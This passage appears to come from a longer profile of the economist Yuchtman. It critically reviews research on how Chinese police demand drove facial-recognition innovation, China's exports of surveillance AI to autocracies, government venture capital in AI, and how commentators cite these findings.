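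The split between commercial and government software is also uncertain. The researchers labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to classify the rest. It identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, although it was 98% accurate about what the software did. The researchers left products with no clear customer out of the commercial group. Their results were similar when they changed the network's settings and, in the earlier paper, when they counted only products classified with higher confidence. Errors in the split do not affect the total number of products, which is the more reliable result.

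The number of products is a poor measure of their quality. But the findings also held when only major new versions were counted, and for software that recognises faces in video, a harder task than matching still photographs. However, Beraja and colleagues describe most of the products as small inventions rather than breakthroughs.

They used exports as another sign of quality, since a firm usually has to be competitive to sell abroad. Firms with politically motivated police contracts were 3.2–3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts from restless prefectures. The researchers describe this as a tripling of the likelihood, but they found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms, and the simplest version of the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

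Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts produced less when a rival won one, and some evidence that these firms produced more commercial software. They studied only facial recognition, so they could not tell whether police demand drew talent or investment away from other kinds of AI.

### Legal limits on police data

Two legal scholars, Pangyue Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and Ernest Lim of the National University of Singapore, make the most direct challenge to the data explanation. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), a study for the 2026 volume of *Law, Innovation and Technology*, they argue that the Chinese state gives AI firms much less access to its data than economists have assumed.

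They read contracts between firms and government agencies. In one, Yitu, a leading facial-recognition firm, sold a system to railway police in Nanjing. The contract required Yitu to return all data and delete its own copies. It also had to hand over the source code and development tools it had made for the project, without keeping copies. A cloud services contract between Huawei and the Sichuan provincial government had similar rules on data and a penalty of 30% of the contract's value for breaking them.

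Cheng and Lim suggest that firms mostly train their software on artificial images, public datasets and data they already own. An engineer at a large AI company told them that firms would rather use these sources than risk breaking the law. In their view, firms produce more after a government contract because the government pays them to solve new problems and adapt their products. Cheng and Lim describe this increase as a rise in patents, but "AI-tocracy" counts registered software.

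Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman had partly anticipated the objection in "Data-intensive Innovation and the State", which notes that the law may limit data sharing but that a firm could still benefit by reusing an algorithm it had trained on the data. The Yitu contract makes even such reuse harder, at least for code written specifically for the police.

Still, Cheng and Lim discuss only a few contracts in detail, and the one with Huawei was not for facial recognition. Firms also do not always keep to their contracts. Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal sharing, and negotiations over sensitive data may be secret. Their explanation, based on payment and custom work, also does not easily explain why firms produced more after data-rich contracts, in places with more cameras, than after data-scarce ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the contracts' value and tasks. Places with more cameras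 may have demanded more advanced systems in ways that the adjustment missed, but that would need evidence.

The evidence that police contracts increase software production is therefore stronger than the evidence that data are the reason. The argument in "AI-tocracy" doesn't depend on the reason, because police purchases would advance the technology whether firms benefited from the data, the money or the practice. But if firms benefited mostly from the money, a democracy could get the same result by spending as much, and an autocracy's freedom to watch its citizens would give its firms less of an advantage.

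### How much depends on AI

Beraja and colleagues tested the parts of the cycle separately. They did not trace a software improvement from one police contract to better control of protest elsewhere, so the full cycle is an inference from its parts. The cycle also has to be strong enough to outweigh the ways autocracies discourage innovation, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful business.

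Beraja and colleagues argue that AI contributes to China's political stability and that repression contributes to its AI innovation. They say they do not think that the stability comes mainly from AI "(yet)", or the innovation mainly from repression. They also think that democracies can benefit from state demand for technology, and mention American military research, which helped to create the internet. But they worry that the effect may matter more in autocracies, which otherwise offer poor conditions for innovation, and that other autocrats could import the technology from China. They went on to study that trade country by country.

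## Surveillance exports, public statements and recent work

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied which countries export and import surveillance AI. China sold to more countries than any other exporter, and autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest. The team finished the first version in December 2022 and the current one in April 2025. In 2026, Kao's website still listed it as a working paper, which the *American Economic Review* had invited the team to resubmit.

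### Finding the deals

International trade statistics have no category for AI, so the researchers had to find the deals themselves. They began with the bibliography of a 2019 report on AI surveillance by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They used software to extract the seller, the two countries and the year from each of the 1,300 sources listed, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 sources described a deal. The researchers then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the Carnegie report, and of other firms on a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. In total, they found 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

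The deals include a "safe city" system that Huawei sold to Laos and security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao. The count includes sales to private companies because many of them are subcontractors for governments. The count also depends on what firms choose to announce. American firms might not announce sales to autocracies, so the researchers excluded the United States and again compared China with other exporters. The results were similar.

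### China's advantage

Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States made 211 with 57. China dealt with 46% more countries, although Beraja and colleagues say "roughly twice as many."

China exports a lot of most things, so these totals don't show that it is unusually strong in surveillance AI. To test that, the researchers compared AI with other frontier technologies, using United Nations trade data on product groups linked to fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. Their model is

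trade link = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls

where a trade link is 1 if one country sold a given technology to another and 0 if it did not. The controls include the two countries' GDP and the distance between them. In an invented example, suppose other exporters sell robots to 40% of countries and surveillance AI to 5%, while China sells robots to 50% and surveillance AI to 45%. China's lead is 10 percentage points in robots and 40 in surveillance AI, so β₃ is 30 points.

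The actual estimate was 47 points, with a standard error of 3. Most countries export no surveillance AI, which makes it easier for China to show a large advantage over the rest of the world. Against the United States alone, China's extra advantage in AI was 17 points, still well beyond what chance would explain.

Beraja and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to subsidies and partly to the police contracts they had studied earlier, since a large home market can prepare firms to sell abroad. The trade data can't separate these causes.

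### Who buys it

The researchers divided importing countries by their score on Polity, a widely used scale of democracy, and counted those scoring 7 or more as mature democracies. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

| Exporter | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

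Mature democracies, which are richer and buy more advanced technology in general, bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies. After adjusting for GDP and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given country, but only about 0.5 points less likely to import surveillance AI. The paper's claim that they are "more likely to import surveillance AI" is therefore true only relative to their imports of other frontier technologies.

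The evidence about China is stronger. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy (standard error 10), while its other frontier exports went about equally often to both groups. No other frontier technology from China showed this pattern, and neither did surveillance AI from the United States. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy China's surveillance AI.

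American firms may refuse some customers. Of the 23 in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on whom they would sell to, starting with Microsoft in 2018. But American exports already leaned towards mature democracies before then, so the announcements did not create the difference. China's tilt towards autocracies was 17 points in those earlier years, but fewer than half the deals date from then, so the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. The researchers had no data on whether Beijing subsidises such sales.

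### Unrest and elections abroad

To study timing, Beraja and colleagues compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself from year to year. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a surveillance AI deal with China was 7 percentage points higher in the same year, or 9 to 10 points with further adjustments. The simplest estimate is not significant at the 5% level, and the adjusted ones are right at the threshold. Imports from the United States did not rise with unrest, nor did mature democracies' imports from China. Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern to surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not.

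Imports rose in the year of the unrest and not in the next two, although the paper's summary describes them as "following" unrest. Because the data are annual, a deal signed in March could come before protests in October of the same year. The measure of unrest is also broad, covering twelve types of event in news reports, including coercion and assault. One of the sample headlines is about police arresting activists in Laos. A government crackdown can therefore count as unrest, and a government that is cracking down may be buying surveillance equipment anyway.

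The researchers then studied elections, using an index of whether the opposition could run freely, the media were biased, voting was peaceful and monitors were present. They compared changes in the index across 46 autocracies and weak democracies between the mid-2000s and about 2020. It fell by 0.56 more in countries that had imported one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. This is a large difference, because the index has a standard deviation of about 0.6 among autocracies and weak democracies.

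This is still only a correlation. A ruler who wants more power may both buy cameras and harass the opposition, so the elections might have got worse without the cameras. "AI-tocracy" used the weather to deal with this kind of problem, but the analysis of elections has no similar outside influence to use. Imports from the United States had a similar but less certain association with worse elections, which also suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than where the technology comes from. Beraja and colleagues therefore describe the imports and the decline as "joint outcomes" of a push for political control.

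They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied the effects of Chinese technology more directly in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025). They compared countries that received technology from Huawei with combinations of other countries chosen to resemble them. They found that the effect on surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and repression over online content depended on the political institutions a country already had. Huawei sells much more than facial recognition, but the result is consistent with the trade paper's finding of no clear decline in elections among mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI.

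### The state as an investor

The Chinese state also owns part of many AI firms. Central and local governments have set up venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared these funds with private ones in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, which appeared in 2025 in an annual volume on innovation policy.

The team combined two investment databases with China's business register to cover 1,863 government funds, which had invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. Most of the money reached companies through other funds, so the researchers followed it through up to four layers of ownership. About 23% of the money, or roughly $210 billion, went to AI firms. By comparison, Chinese government bodies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year. However, the researchers defined AI firms broadly and identified 1.4 million of them from registration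 records.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal regions, while government funds are also common in poorer inland ones. Government funds tended to choose AI firms that had produced less software, but these firms then increased their output faster than firms with private investors. Part of the difference in growth may come from their low starting point, since a firm with two products can double its output by making two more.

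Of the 9,623 AI firms with venture funding in the data, 4,115 had both government and private investors. The government invested first in 71% of these, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI). Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund picked a firm directly than when the money came through another fund. Beraja, Peng and colleagues conclude that private investors respond to the government's choice of firm and not just to its money.

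Investors could learn from that choice that a firm is good, or only that officials favour it and will help it. The second would still be useful to an investor but would be weaker evidence of the officials' skill at spotting talent. The study describes patterns and does not establish what the firms would have done without the money. SCCEI adds that it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost.

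### Statements to the public and policymakers

Yuchtman has written all his popular articles on AI with co-authors. The first about "AI-tocracy" was "Autocratic AI dystopias: From science fiction to social science fact", a 2021 column with Beraja, Kao and Yang for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. They updated it in 2023 for VoxDev, a similar site on development. In 2022 he took part in an event on "The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China" at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

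The group made its main policy proposal in a 2023 version of the trade study for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue that governments should regulate trade in facial recognition like trade in other products with global externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the deal. In their view, the software may rely on an unethical input, as goods made with child labour do, in this case data collected for political repression. Like products that pollute, it can also do harm after the sale, when the buyer uses it to take away people's rights. And like technologies with civilian and military uses, it has both legitimate and dangerous customers.

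These comparisons support different rules. A concern about inputs would justify restricting software because of how a firm trained it, even if the buyer were a well-run democracy, while a concern about use would justify checking the buyer, wherever the software came from. Beraja and colleagues do not choose between these rules or say who would enforce them, although they stress that countries must be able to commit credibly to enforcement. Securing that commitment would be a serious difficulty because the largest exporter is China and the buyers of most concern are governments that want the technology.

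Yuchtman, Beraja and Yang repeated the proposal in a Project Syndicate article in July 2024. In the Taipei Times (2024) version, they call for "tighter AI trade regulation" that still lets consumers and firms benefit from facial recognition. They also keep the research's main caveat, that imports and weaker institutions both result from a regime's pursuit of control.

Beraja has gone further in his own remarks, telling *Wired* that Chinese exports "may kind of flip" importing countries "to become more autocratic", as MIT News reported. Yuchtman has lectured on AI without his co-authors, including a 2021 keynote in Berlin on "AI-tocracy" and a 2023 keynote to Spain's economic association on data, AI and the state. The only recent commentaries he lists as sole author are a 2023 VoxEU column, "Observing Freedom's Vanishing Act", and a 2024 book chapter on the erosion of Israel's democracy and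 the popular response. He has made no known public statement in 2025 or 2026 on advanced AI, extinction risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### How others use the findings

Other writers often leave out the caveats. In a 2026 column for GeekWire, a technology news site, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni discussed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI removes the cost of watching everyone. He wrote that "the evidence is no longer hypothetical" and cited "AI-tocracy" as showing a feedback loop in which unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, which then suppresses later unrest.

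Etzioni fairly summarizes the paper's claims about unrest, but he presents both steps as equally certain, although the evidence that the purchases reduce unrest is the weaker of the two. He also leaves out the effect on innovation, which is the other half of the cycle. The paper did not measure what surveillance costs or whether it reaches everyone, so it supports only part of Harari's argument.

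City A.M.'s *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds* similarly used the venture capital study to ask why Britain has no such funds, reporting that the research had "found significant benefits". But Beraja, Peng and colleagues explain the role of China's funds partly by conditions there, including limits on where entrepreneurs can move and uncertainty about government policy. Government funds may have less to add where those problems are smaller.

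### Universities, elites and protest

AI is a small part of Yuchtman's work, the subject of four of the 31 publications and working papers on his Oxford CV. RePEc lists no new AI working paper by him since 2024. His other recent work includes two papers with Ernesto Dal Bó, Karolina Hutkova and Lukas Leucht on how trade and the East India Company helped finance the British state in the eighteenth century.

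He has also kept working on protest with Cantoni, Kao and Yang. Their 2024 review article, "Protests", covers 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020. Protest in autocracies and weak democracies departed from its earlier trend during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. A country's economic performance in a given year had little to do with how much protest it saw. People's values helped predict who took part, as they had among students in Hong Kong. Researchers have paid disproportionate attention to the United States, China and Russia, according to the review.

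Much of his newest work is about universities, which were also the subject of his early research on medieval Germany and the setting for his experiments in Hong Kong. His presidential address to the Association for Comparative Economic Studies in January 2024, "School Ties", was about their role in social movements. Later that year, he and Harnoor Kaur published an article on the same subject, "Protests on Campus". In 2025 he published a sole-authored paper, "Universities and the contested creation of the elite".
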